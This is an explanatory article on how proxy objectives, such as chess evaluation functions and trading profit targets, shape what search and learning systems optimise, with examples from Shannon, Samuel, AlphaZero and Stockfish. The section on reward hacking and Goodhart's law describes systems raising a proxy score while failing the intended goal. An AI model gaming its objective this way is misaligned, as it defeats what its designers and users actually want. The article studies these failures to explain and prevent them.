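# Proxy objectives in game-playing and trading AI: how evaluation functions and profit targets shape optimisation

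## Goals, proxies and optimisers

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a designer builds a system to maximise in place of the result the designer wants. A chess program cannot compute who will win from most positions, so it maximises a proxy such as the balance of pieces or an estimated chance of winning. A trading system maximises profit, or profit per unit of risk, as a proxy for whatever its owner, its clients and the public want from it. Proxies can work very well (chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s), but a system can also increase its proxy while the result the designer wants gets worse.

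Légal's mate, an old opening trap in chess, is a small example. White lets Black capture the queen, then gives checkmate two moves later with a bishop and two knights. Suppose a program plays Black, counts pieces at their usual values (9 for a queen, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn) and looks one move ahead for each side. Taking the queen scores +5, since White has already won a pawn and can win back a bishop. Taking a knight instead, the sound move, scores −1, so the program takes the queen and loses.

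LJM, a Chicago investment firm, sold options on US share-index futures, much as an insurer sells policies against a crash. In February 2018 its funds lost roughly 80% of their value, more than $1 billion, over two trading days. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later sued the firm. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2021), the strategy offered "relatively stable profits", and the worst day for LJM's mutual fund until then had been a loss of about 9%. People ran these portfolios, but a program trained on the daily profits would have had the same record to learn from.

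The queen and the profits were both real. In each case, a figure available immediately served as a proxy for a later result, but it stopped predicting that result while someone was trying to increase the figure.

The *intended goal* is what the designer or user wants the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it, such as checkmate or savings that grow without a ruinous loss. The *proxy objective* is the number used in its place. The *optimiser* is the process that increases the proxy. A poor proxy does little damage under a weak optimiser, because a chess program that moves almost at random will rarely find the positions where counting pieces is misleading.

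### Two kinds of optimiser

The first kind is search. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that a machine could in principle trace every line of play to its end and label each position won, drawn or lost. It would have to examine about 10^120 variations, which at one per microsecond takes more than 10^90 years for the first move. So the machine has to stop early and apply an *evaluation function*, a rule that gives a position a number without playing the game out. Minimax search then turns those numbers into a move:

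1. List White's legal moves and, for each of them, Black's legal replies.
2. Score every resulting position, with high numbers favouring White.
3. For each White move, keep the lowest score among the replies, on the assumption that Black will choose it.
4. Play the White move with the highest surviving score.

In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores among the replies to each move are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move and expects +1. A deeper search keeps choosing the highest score on White's turns and the lowest on Black's, without checking whether the scores are right.

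The second kind of optimiser is reinforcement learning, which improves by trial. The learner has a *policy*, a rule that says which action to take in each situation. After each step it receives a *reward*, a number, and training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more reward in total. In symbols, training tries to raise

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the policy, the r's are the successive rewards, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Rewards often arrive long after the move that earned them. Many methods therefore also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the total reward still to come from a given situation. If a position has a value of 0.5, and the next move brings no reward but leads to a position with a value of 0.7, the method nudges the 0.5 upwards.

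All this assumes that a single running total can express the goal, which is known as the reward hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) explain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the hypothesis holds only if the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires every pair of outcomes to be comparable. Another excludes risk-sensitive objectives, which is a problem for trading because an owner may care a lot about how losses cluster.

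### Estimates and targets

The same piece values can play two quite different roles.

In a search program, evaluation scores estimate a later result. The program scores the positions at the edge of its search, uses those scores to pick a move, then discards them and scores afresh after the opponent's reply. When the search reaches an actual result, the program uses that instead of an estimate. Shannon gave the king a value of 200, more than all the other terms combined, so that checkmate outweighs any gain in material. He noted that such a program will readily sacrifice its queen if the resulting gain falls within its search.

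In a learning system, the designer can use the same values as rewards for captures, which makes them a target that the system pursues for its own sake. Suppose White can either give mate at once or first take a queen and two rooks and give mate twenty moves later. As rewards, the captures make the slow line worth 19 and the quick mate worth 0. In an evaluation function, the same values put the quick mate at 200 and the captures, with no mate yet in view, at 19. Adding a reward of 100 for winning does not fix the target, because the slow line then earns 119 and the quick mate only 100. A discount of 1% a move makes the two nearly equal (about 99 for the slow line and 100 for the quick mate, if the captures come at moves 5, 10 and 15), so the choice between them depends on a setting that the designer probably picked for other reasons.

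Later results can correct an error in an estimate, and deeper search or more data usually helps. Nothing inside the system can correct a target that differs from the intended goal, so a better optimiser only pursues the wrong target more thoroughly. A learned value function estimates total reward, so it inherits any flaws in the reward. In trading, the distinction between estimates and targets is even less clear. A backtest, which tests a strategy on past prices, estimates future profit, but developers turn it into a target whenever they keep trying variants until one looks good.

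### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy in a way that fails the intended goal. Skalse et al. (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

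Unhackable proxies are very rare. The true and proxy returns are both linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If policies are points on a map, the two returns are planes above it. Unless one plane is flat or both slope in exactly the same direction, some path across the map climbs one and descends the other. So if the learner may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy that differs from the true reward in any way that matters is hackable. If the learner is limited to a short list of policies, there may be no such path. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which restates and corrects the theorem, confirms that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite lists under a mild condition.

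The definition is broad. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, knowing that a proxy is hackable is not enough to tell whether training will produce a good or bad policy. Laidlaw and others proposed a narrower test in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts optimisation as hacking only if the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) checks for hacking during training by looking for steps at which Ĵ rises while J falls, but notes that this misses an exploit present from the start. Neither test counts it as hacking when a chess learner spends twenty extra moves collecting pieces but still wins every game, which seems right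 if the owner wanted only wins.

### Four ways for the link to break

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with a goal once somebody uses it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

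| Variant | What breaks the link | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky noise | Last year's best-performing fund owed part of its return to luck |
| Extremal | High scores lie outside the range where the link held | Extra pieces usually mean a win, but not when the opponent gave up a queen for a mating attack |
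| Causal | Somebody acts on the proxy without moving the goal | Winning players give many checks, but pointless checks do not win games |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the proxy | An opponent who knows that a program counts pieces offers it a queen |

The mechanisms often occur together, and Légal's mate fits at least two of the rows. They differ in how much warning they give. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional kind unavoidable for any inexact measure, yet *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat. Both can be right, because the gap between the proxy and the goal never closes, but anyone who knows roughly how noisy the scores are can predict its size and adjust the high ones downward. Extremal failures come with a sharp change in behaviour, and past data may show no sign of it.

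The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on how its error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simplest model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the very highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. This is a particular concern in finance, where extreme daily returns are far more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

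### The selection effect

The size of the regressional variant can be calculated exactly in the simplest case. There, N options all have a true value of 0, each option's score includes an independent normal error with standard deviation 1, and the optimiser chooses the option with the highest score.

For N = 2 the answer needs only a line of algebra. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The average of the two scores is 0 in expectation. The gap has an expected size of 2/√π, about 1.13, so the better score averages 0.56 although neither option is worth anything. For general N, the best score falls below x only if all N scores do, which has probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With φ for the normal density, the expected best score is

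E(best) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

| Number of equal options | Average best score |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

The expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws grows slowly with N. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the values for N up to ten from a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the value for 100. A common approximation, √(2 ln N), overestimates the expected maximum. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) recommends it only for enormous N, since its value of 4.29 at N = 10,000 is still too high.

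The effect does not require equally good options or a normal curve. Ben-Haim gives a proof that assumes only that scores are right on average. The chosen option scores at least as high as the truly best one, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero. Differences in true value shrink the effect. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.22.

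If the options are equally good, the effect does no harm by itself, because only the forecast is wrong. It does harm when somebody acts on the forecast, for instance by staking more money on it. It also does harm when some scores are noisier than others, because the noisiest options then take most of the top places in the ranking.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading models, estimates how high a score luck alone can produce when many strategies are tried. It uses the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The project had logged 545 trials when it evaluated its main strategies over 139 days. Over so short a period, luck moves a daily Sharpe ratio by about 0.085 either way, and the luckiest of 545 independent trials without skill would average about three times that, or 0.26 a day. This is equivalent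 to an annual ratio above 4, and none of the study's strategies came near it.

### Why games and markets differ as test cases

A game has a final result that everybody accepts. Shannon chose chess partly because its ultimate goal, checkmate, is sharply defined. Anyone who doubts a chess program's proxy can have the program play a thousand games and count its wins. If the program captures more pieces but wins fewer games, the proxy is faulty.

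Trading, unlike a game, has no last move at which to check the proxy, so a strategy with a rare, ruinous loss can look sound for years. The parties also have different goals. LJM's investors kept asking how much they could lose in a crash. The SEC alleged that LJM's managers gave them false worst-case figures and took on more risk to reach their return targets, while assets grew from about $450 million to $1.3 billion in two years and brought the managers millions of dollars in pay. The holders of the options LJM had sold presumably profited from the crash. Whether the proxy failed therefore depends on whose goal is used to judge it. The lawsuit did not establish the managers' goal, because the defendants accepted final judgments without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2025).

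## What a position score measures in chess, draughts and Go

A position score is a forecast of how the game will end, and in a few games, such as Nim, the forecast can be exact. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon cited a known rule that the player about to move will lose against correct play if every column has an even number of ones when the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches (01, 10 and 11) have two ones in each column, so the player about to move is in a losing position.

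An exact score for chess would have only three values: +1 for a won position, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Nobody knows a quick way to compute it, so Shannon proposed an approximate score with a more or less continuous range. He also thought a graded score suited practical play, because a player who is a queen ahead has an easy win and a player who is a pawn ahead may have a very difficult one, though the exact score would be +1 in both cases. This difference matters only to players who make mistakes. Shannon wrote that two perfect players would look at the pieces for a moment, and then one would resign or they would agree to a draw. A graded score is therefore a forecast of results between players of some particular strength, even if its designer never specifies which players.

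### Shannon's formula

Shannon's example of an evaluation function, from 1950, is

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3ΔB + 3ΔN + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM.

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's, so ΔQ is +1 if White has one more queen. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count three kinds of weak pawn: doubled (two on one file), backward (behind the friendly pawns on neighbouring files) and isolated (with no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file). M is the number of legal moves.

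Suppose White has a rook and five pawns, and Black has a bishop, a knight and four pawns. The kings cancel, and material is level at 10 points each. White has 20 legal moves to Black's 30, which lowers the score by 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. White also has one more doubled pawn than Black, which lowers it by another 0.5. The score is −1.5, so by this formula Black is ahead by the equivalent of a pawn and a half.

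All of Black's lead comes from the two smallest coefficients, which Shannon called rough estimates. The mobility coefficient of 0.1 makes ten legal moves worth one pawn. If it were 0.05, Black's lead would shrink to one pawn.

Giving the king a value of 200 lets the score account for checkmate. The rules end the game before anyone captures a king, but a program can treat mate as the loss of the king, so the same minimax search handles both mates and captures. The value of 200 safely outweighs everything else in the score, because a player who has promoted all eight pawns and kept every other piece has 103 points of material, and mobility could add about 20 more.

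The other terms have no such guarantee. Shannon stressed that the piece values apply only "other things being equal", and he wrote that particular positions could probably contradict any principle of chess. He also restricted the formula to quiet positions, because a count taken halfway through an exchange of queens is wrong by 9 points. A deeper search exposes this error.

The weights also affect a program's style of play. Shannon pointed out that heavy penalties for positional weaknesses would produce a positional player, so a designer can choose weights to reflect a preferred style as well as to predict the result. He thought designers should set the weights by experiment, and suggested a higher-level program that would adjust them to win the greatest percentage of games. But the methods of self-improvement he had considered did not seem practical to him.

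### Samuel's draughts program

A player wins at draughts (checkers in the United States) by leaving the opponent without a legal move. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a draughts program he had built in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program searched ahead by minimax and scored positions with a weighted sum, much as Shannon had proposed, and it adjusted the weights itself. The dominant term was piece advantage, with a king counting for one and a half ordinary men. Samuel computed this term so that an even trade raised the score of the side that was ahead, because trades usually help that side.

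Samuel's draughts program chose the remaining terms from a list of 38 and used 16 at a time. Some came from draughts experts. Others had little to do with what players say about the game, such as a measure of how the pieces spread out around one diagonal, which Samuel found more or less by accident.

He needed a way to tell whether a weight was too high or too low. Waiting for the result of the game would give one signal for some thirty moves, so he used the program's own later scores:

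1. Score the current position with the weighted sum and store the score.
2. After a move by each side, search ahead from the new position and take the minimax score.
3. Subtract the stored score from the new one. If the difference is positive, the stored score was probably too low, so give more weight to the terms that favoured the program and less to those that counted against it. If the difference is negative, do the opposite.

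Samuel's draughts program kept a running correlation between the sign of each term in its scoring function and the sign of the difference between a position's score and the score found by searching ahead. It set the terms' weights from those correlations. Samuel reasoned that a score that already agreed with the search several moves ahead would make the search reach further. If the agreement were perfect, scoring a position would be as good as playing it out to the end.

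The rule requires each score to match later scores, but, as Samuel admitted in a footnote, scores can agree without having any connection to winning. A program that scored positions by counting the squares on the board would get the same number before and after every move. The difference would always be zero, so the program would have no error to learn from.

Samuel therefore computed the piece advantage separately and gave it a weight that the learning procedure could not change. He regarded this term as part of the program's instructions. He wrote that if he reversed its sign, the program would play give-away draughts, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at that. The program's task was thus to gain pieces, as a proxy for leaving the opponent without a move.

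Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, later objected that the fixed term made useless solutions less likely but didn't rule them out. The adjustable terms can cancel it. Suppose the fixed term is 8 times the piece advantage, and one adjustable term always equals the piece advantage. A weight of −8 on that term brings the total to zero in every position, so all the scores agree again. Real features would not match the piece advantage exactly, but a partial cancellation would still weaken the one part of the score that Samuel had tied to the game.

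There is some evidence that this happened. During long runs of self-play, in which one copy of the program played another, the learning copy sometimes got worse. After too many losses, usually three, the program set the learning copy's largest adjustable weight to zero. Samuel thought this freed it from a set of weights that no small change could improve. Sutton and Barto suggested that the weights might instead have drifted towards producing scores that were consistent but had little to do with winning. We can't tell from Samuel's records which explanation is right.

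The program did learn, though. In 28 games of an early series, the learning copy won 16 and lost 12 against a copy whose weights stayed fixed during each game, and fairly good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable". After Samuel made the learning more stable, the figures for the first 28 games were 18 wins, 4 losses and 6 draws. (He warned that the two series were not strictly comparable.)

Samuel ran into another problem in a version that memorised positions and their scores. Two kings against one is nearly always a win. Once the program had stored enough of these positions, every move it considered led to a winning score, including moves that only wasted time. Samuel fixed this by shrinking the score slightly for each move between a position and the outcome, so the program preferred quick wins and slow losses. He reported that several early attempts at learning had failed because they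 lacked this "sense of direction".

### From hand-set weights to neural networks

For decades the strongest chess programs kept Shannon's design and added terms to it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions on roughly 8,000 features, and its developers set most of the weights by hand.

Adding terms to the evaluation function did not correct the experts' misjudgements. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), which Vladimir Kramnik wrote with Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, gives an example. Programs of the 1990s gave White an advantage of about a pawn in the endgame from the Berlin Defence. Kramnik judged that Black's only real problems were a king that could no longer castle and rooks that were hard to connect, and he used the opening successfully against Kasparov, from whom he took the world title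 in 2000. Modern programs score most of these positions as equal.

Stockfish, an open-source program that has long been among the strongest in the world, went from hand-set to learned scores. Its hand-written evaluation combined chess concepts that experts had chosen and volunteers had tuned through huge numbers of test games. From Stockfish 12, in 2020, a neural network took over most of the scoring. The network worked from basic inputs such as the positions of the pieces, according to the Stockfish project's wiki, as quoted in a post on the chess site Lichess. Its developers trained it on scores from moderate-depth searches of millions of positions. This was Samuel's idea of matching a quick score to the result of a search, applied on a far larger scale.

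According to the wiki, the old evaluation is about 250 Elo points weaker than the neural one. (Elo is the rating scale used in chess, and with a 250-point gap the stronger side scores about 81% of the available points.) The developers still kept the hand-written code for several releases. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the note to the change that deleted it, explains that they had hoped to draw on it for new inputs to the network but never did. When they removed it in August 2023, it made up about a quarter of the program and scored only positions nearly decided by a difference in material, where its speed was useful. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it, has a second neural network for scoring easily decided positions quickly.

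The network in the more recent Stockfish 18 also takes as input which pieces are under threat, a kind of information that Shannon listed among possible terms in 1950. Its developers can train networks on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. As the search runs, it adjusts the network's scores using patterns in its earlier results.

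Unlike Samuel's rule, AlphaZero's training tied the score to the results of finished games. Its neural network gives each position a value v between −1 and 1. AlphaZero played against itself, and each game ended with a result z of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training reduced the average of (z − v)². That average is smallest when v equals the mean result from the position, so v estimates the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A constant score would give a larger average error because different positions have different mean results.

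### Piece values recovered from AlphaZero

DeepMind's researchers never told AlphaZero what a queen is worth. Tomašev and colleagues recovered piece values afterwards, from the games AlphaZero had played against itself at about one second a move. They took positions from 10,000 games and fitted a deliberately crude formula,

g = tanh(w₀ + w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅),

where the d's are the differences between the two sides in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. They chose the weights that best predicted the result of the game, then divided them all by the weight for a pawn. The answers were 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

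These are close to the values human players had settled on. People had also tried to derive such values from theory, as the Chess Programming Wiki's *Point Value* recounts. In 1876 H. M. Taylor assumed that a piece is worth the average number of squares it controls, which gives 3, 5, 8 and 13 for knight, bishop, rook and queen. That makes a bishop worth almost two knights, which no strong player believes. A later version used the chance that a piece placed at random gives check from a square where the king can't capture it. Rescaled, this gives 3, 3.5, 5.5 and 10. The statistician Jack Good called these values good but the modification artificial. The only evidence for the new measure was that it agreed with what players already thought.

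AlphaZero's values have better support because they come from game results. Even so, small differences between systems can matter. The last column of the table shows the score for the material in the earlier example, a rook and five pawns against a bishop, a knight and four pawns.

| Source of values | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Balance for White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shannon, 1950 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
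| Alan Turing, 1953 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 10 | −0.5 |
| Larry Kaufman, 1999 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5 | 9.75 | −0.5 |
| Fruit (a chess program) and others, 2005 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | −1 |
| AlphaZero's games, 2020 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 | +0.25 |

A program that counted only material would favour this trade as White under the last set of values but avoid it under the three sets above.

Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating their piece values as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are longer and less varied than human games. The values also reflect only which pieces the winners tended to have. Strong players seldom give up a queen without getting something in return, so a value fitted to their games probably understates how much simply losing one hurts a player's chances of winning.

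The values also depend on the rules. The same study trained AlphaZero on variants of chess. In one, pawns can also move sideways, and a queen is worth only 5.92 pawns and a knight 1.8. In another, pawns can advance two squares at a time from anywhere on the board, and a queen is worth 7.12. The queen moves as usual in both variants, but pawns are more useful, and piece values are measured in pawns.

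### What a score of +1 means

When chess programs scored positions mostly by counting material, +1 meant an advantage worth one pawn. A neural network's output has no such unit, so Stockfish's developers redefined what one pawn means in its scores. According to Stockfish's FAQ, a score of 1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning. A score of 0.0 means that a win and a loss are equally likely and a draw is almost certain.

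A probability of winning is defined only for a particular pair of players. In Stockfish's *WDL model* (win, draw, loss), both players are Stockfish. A score of 1.0 means that Stockfish would win half the time if it played itself from this position at move 32, at the longer of the time limits its developers use for testing. The chance of winning at a given score also changes over the course of a game, so the *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer*, a tool for exploring the conversion, takes the total material left on the board as an input. It counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. These are Shannon's piece values, which Stockfish no longer uses to evaluate positions but which are still used to convert its scores into probabilities.

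Lichess converts the same scores differently. A forum post there, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using*, sets the two methods side by side. With c for the score in hundredths of a pawn, the Lichess formula is

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1).

At a score of 1.0 (c = 100) this comes to 59%. When Stockfish plays itself, the side with this score would win half the games and draw nearly all the rest, which is about 75% of the points if a draw counts as half. The Lichess curve does not reach 75% until the score is about 3.0. Lichess fitted its curve to games between people rated around 2300, strong players who still give away far more advantages than Stockfish does. Both conversions can be accurate for the players they describe, but applying Stockfish's 75% to a +1.0 score in a game between people like these would overstate the expected result.

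Draws make a single number ambiguous in another way. If a draw counts as half a win, an expected score of 50% could describe a certain draw or a position that each side wins half the time. AlphaZero had this limitation, and so did Leela until July 2019. Since then, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), its networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. A program with all three numbers can treat the two positions differently if its user prefers one.

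### Winning, winning by more, and beating a particular opponent

AlphaZero's score covered only the result of the game. In a variant that allowed players to capture their own pieces, AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen, mostly in winning positions where it had no need to. This is a 9-point blunder by Shannon's count, but AlphaZero's score did not penalise it because the game was still won. AlphaZero's training also had no discount to favour quicker wins, so it had no equivalent of Samuel's sense of direction. Such moves do no harm if the intended goal is to win, but an owner who also wants short games, or games that people can learn from, would have to put that into the score.

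The choice is clearer in Go, because a game ends with a count of points, but a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, chose moves to maximise its chance of winning. When it was ahead, it often played safe moves that gave up points, some of which looked like mistakes to commentators. If it led by ten points and could remove the opponent's last chance of a comeback by giving up three, it would do so, whereas a program that maximises the margin would keep the points. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point in the first game of their match, but the narrow margin did not show that AlphaGo had been in danger of losing.

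Win probability is less useful for choosing moves when it hardly varies between them. If every move wins 99.9% of the time, small errors in the estimates decide which one the program plays, and it may give up points without making the win any safer. The same happens when the program is far behind and every move has almost no chance of winning. In a handicap game of Go, the stronger player normally starts in this position because the weaker player begins with extra stones on the board.

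KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu introduced in 2019, deals with this by adding a score term. Winning still counts most, but a larger margin in points also earns some credit. Each extra point counts for less as the margin grows, which limits how much a huge lead can add. The term helps KataGo choose between moves when a game is nearly decided, and makes the program more useful to people who want to know how many points a move loses.

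The credit for points has to stay small, as an invented example shows. A Go program is choosing among three moves, which would defend its territory, expand into open space, or complicate the position with a difficult fight.

| Move | Outcomes against an equal opponent | Chance of winning | Average margin | Chance of beating a weaker opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defend | Wins by 2 or loses by 2 | 80% | +1.2 | 85% |
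| Expand | Wins by 20 or loses by 10 | 70% | +11 | 80% |
| Complicate | Wins by 10 or loses by 10 | 60% | +2 | 95% |

A program plays defensively if it maximises its chance of winning against an equal opponent, and expands if it maximises the average margin. If it maximises its chance of beating an opponent known to be weaker, it complicates the position.

Now suppose the program scores a move as the chance of winning, minus the chance of losing, plus k for each point of average margin. Defending scores 0.6 + 1.2k and expanding scores 0.4 + 11k. Below a k of about 0.02 the program defends, and the margin only separates moves with similar winning chances. Above 0.02 it expands, giving up ten percentage points of winning chance for about ten points on the board. (KataGo's actual term is not a straight line, but its designer faces the same trade-off in setting its size.)

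Chess has no margin of victory, but the value of a draw can similarly depend on the opponent. A strong player who needs to beat a weaker one will often avoid a safe line that leads to a draw. Chess programs imitate this with a *contempt* setting, which lowers the value of a draw. Suppose a solid move leads to a win 20% of the time, a draw 75% and a loss 5%, and a sharp move leads to a win 45% of the time, a draw 20% and a loss 35%. With a draw worth half a point, the solid move has an expected score of 0.575 and the sharp one 0.55. If the user lowers the value of a draw to 0.4, the solid move falls to 0.5 and the sharp one only to 0.53, so the program plays the sharp move. The two moves score equally when a draw is worth about 0.45.

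In this simple form, contempt is a crude proxy for the opponent's weakness. It lowers the score of every draw by the same amount, whether the opponent could hold the position easily or would need to find ten difficult moves in a row. It can also make a program reject a draw that it should accept. Leela's more recent contempt setting instead uses the rating gap between the two players to recalculate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, which is possible because Leela's networks predict all three.

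In odds games, the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, so a useful score has to predict which positions a weaker opponent will misplay. Shannon's formula puts a side without its queen at −9. A network trained on games between equal, very strong players would rate nearly every move from there as a loss, so its scores would give little help in choosing a move. Leela's developers have therefore trained special networks for giving piece odds. Equal trades are usually bad for the side giving odds because they leave the opponent with fewer chances to make mistakes. Samuel had hand-coded a version of that rule into his piece-advantage term.

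A move that scores well by this forecast may be poor against an opponent who finds the right reply, so test games between two equally strong programs would be the wrong way to judge an odds network. Similarly, Stockfish's wins over amateurs would be of little use in predicting its results against Leela.

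## How search exploits errors in a position score

A search program compares a huge number of positions and plays towards the one with the best score, which may be the best only because the score is wrong. Some of these errors are random, and choosing the top score from so many positions favours those overrated by chance. Others are systematic, and because the program also picks the moves that lead to the scored position, it can steer into positions that its evaluation function scores wrongly. Hans Berliner named the classic case the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973).

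### A bishop that White cannot save

*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives a position in which Black's pawns have trapped a white bishop on a4. A pawn on b5 attacks the bishop. Its only retreat is b3, where a second pawn can attack it by advancing from c5 to c4. White can get a pawn for the bishop but can't save it. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) sets out the moves in modern notation.

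Suppose the program searches three plies (a ply is one move by one player) and then plays out any captures. It uses Larry Kaufman's values of 3.25 for a bishop and 5 for a rook.

1. The retreat loses the bishop for a pawn, by 1.Bb3 c4 2.Bxc4 bxc4. This scores −2.25.
2. The search also tries 1.e5, which attacks a knight with a pawn. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material is level. Black does better with 1...dxe5, winning the pawn.
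3. White replies 2.Bb3, which is the third ply. Black now has no capture that wins the bishop. The threat is still c4, but c4 isn't a capture, so the program doesn't examine it. The line scores −1, for the lost pawn.
4. The program plays 1.e5, because −1 is better than −2.25.

After 1...dxe5 the bishop is still under attack. The program searches again and finds 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for a bishop. This lowers its score by 1.75, again less than the 2.25 for losing the bishop, so the program plays 2.Rxd7.

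| What White gives up before the bishop | Score when the search stops | Material once the bishop has gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| A pawn | −1 | −3.25 |
| A pawn, then a rook for a bishop | −2.75 | −5 |

(With Shannon's value of 3 for a bishop, the program would be indifferent about the rook, since a rook for a bishop and a bishop for a pawn would both cost 2.)

Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a clear lead into a hopeless position. He thought the root cause was that, for such a program, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist".

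A five-ply search would avoid the pawn sacrifice here, because it would reach the loss of the bishop after 1.e5 as well. Some programs of the time got this benefit with little extra computation by checking each new best line two plies further. Berliner pointed out that this check catches a threat that takes one move to carry out but not one that takes two. A deeper search can also fail if the losing side has enough ways to delay the loss. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* quotes an example from the computer scientist Tony Marsland. A white bishop attacks Black's queen, which can't leave the diagonal because its own king stands behind it. Black can block with four pawns, one after another. Each block loses a pawn and uses up two plies, so even an eight-ply search may end with the queen still on the board and score the position as if giving up four pawns had saved it.

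The horizon can also make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White can push a pawn to the seventh rank at once, and Black must give up a knight to stop it. If White made two bishop moves first, the pawn would be certain to become a queen. A three-ply search doesn't look far enough ahead to find the queen, so the program wins the knight instead and must then give the difficult mate with a bishop and knight.

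An opponent who knows about the horizon can exploit it. In 1983 Friedel did this to the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer, in a position where the computer had an easy win but a doomed knight in the corner. If White took the knight, Black's king would advance and its pawns would decide the game. Friedel moved his king away instead. The computer could have won by ignoring the knight, but its search kept finding that White could return to capture it. It gave up a pawn to delay the capture, later gave up another, and the game ended in a draw.

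### Searching until the captures stop

Shannon advised scoring only quiet positions and gave a rough test for them. He considered a position unsettled if a less valuable piece attacked a more valuable one, if some piece had more attackers than defenders, or if it involved certain checks. The program would follow each line until the position settled, for at least two moves and at most about ten.

Most chess programs do something similar with a *quiescence search* at the end of the main search. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Quiescence*, the player to move can either accept the current score, known as standing pat, or make a capture and continue. Suppose the main search ends just after White's queen takes a pawn, with the count at +1 for White. Black can accept +1 or retake the queen with a pawn, which makes the count −8, and minimax keeps the −8.

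Standing pat assumes that some quiet move is at least as good as making no move. This assumption fails in zugzwang, where every move makes things worse, and it can fail when the player is in check. Many programs therefore search every escape from check. Quiescence searches are short, but a program runs so many of them that they account for about 50% to 90% of the positions it examines.

In Berliner's example, the program ran a quiescence search but still lost the bishop, because the search covered only captures and the threat was a quiet pawn move. Shannon's test would also have missed the danger, because after 2.Bb3 the pawn is still on c5 and doesn't yet attack the bishop. A program could add quiet threats to the quiescence search, but most positions contain many moves that threaten something, so the extra search would soon grow as fast as the main one.

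Berliner's own remedy was to apply the same rules throughout the search and examine far fewer moves. His program CAPS-II regularly searched ten plies ahead when the best programs managed five. It solved many tactical problems that those programs could not, but he admitted that it did not play a good complete game.

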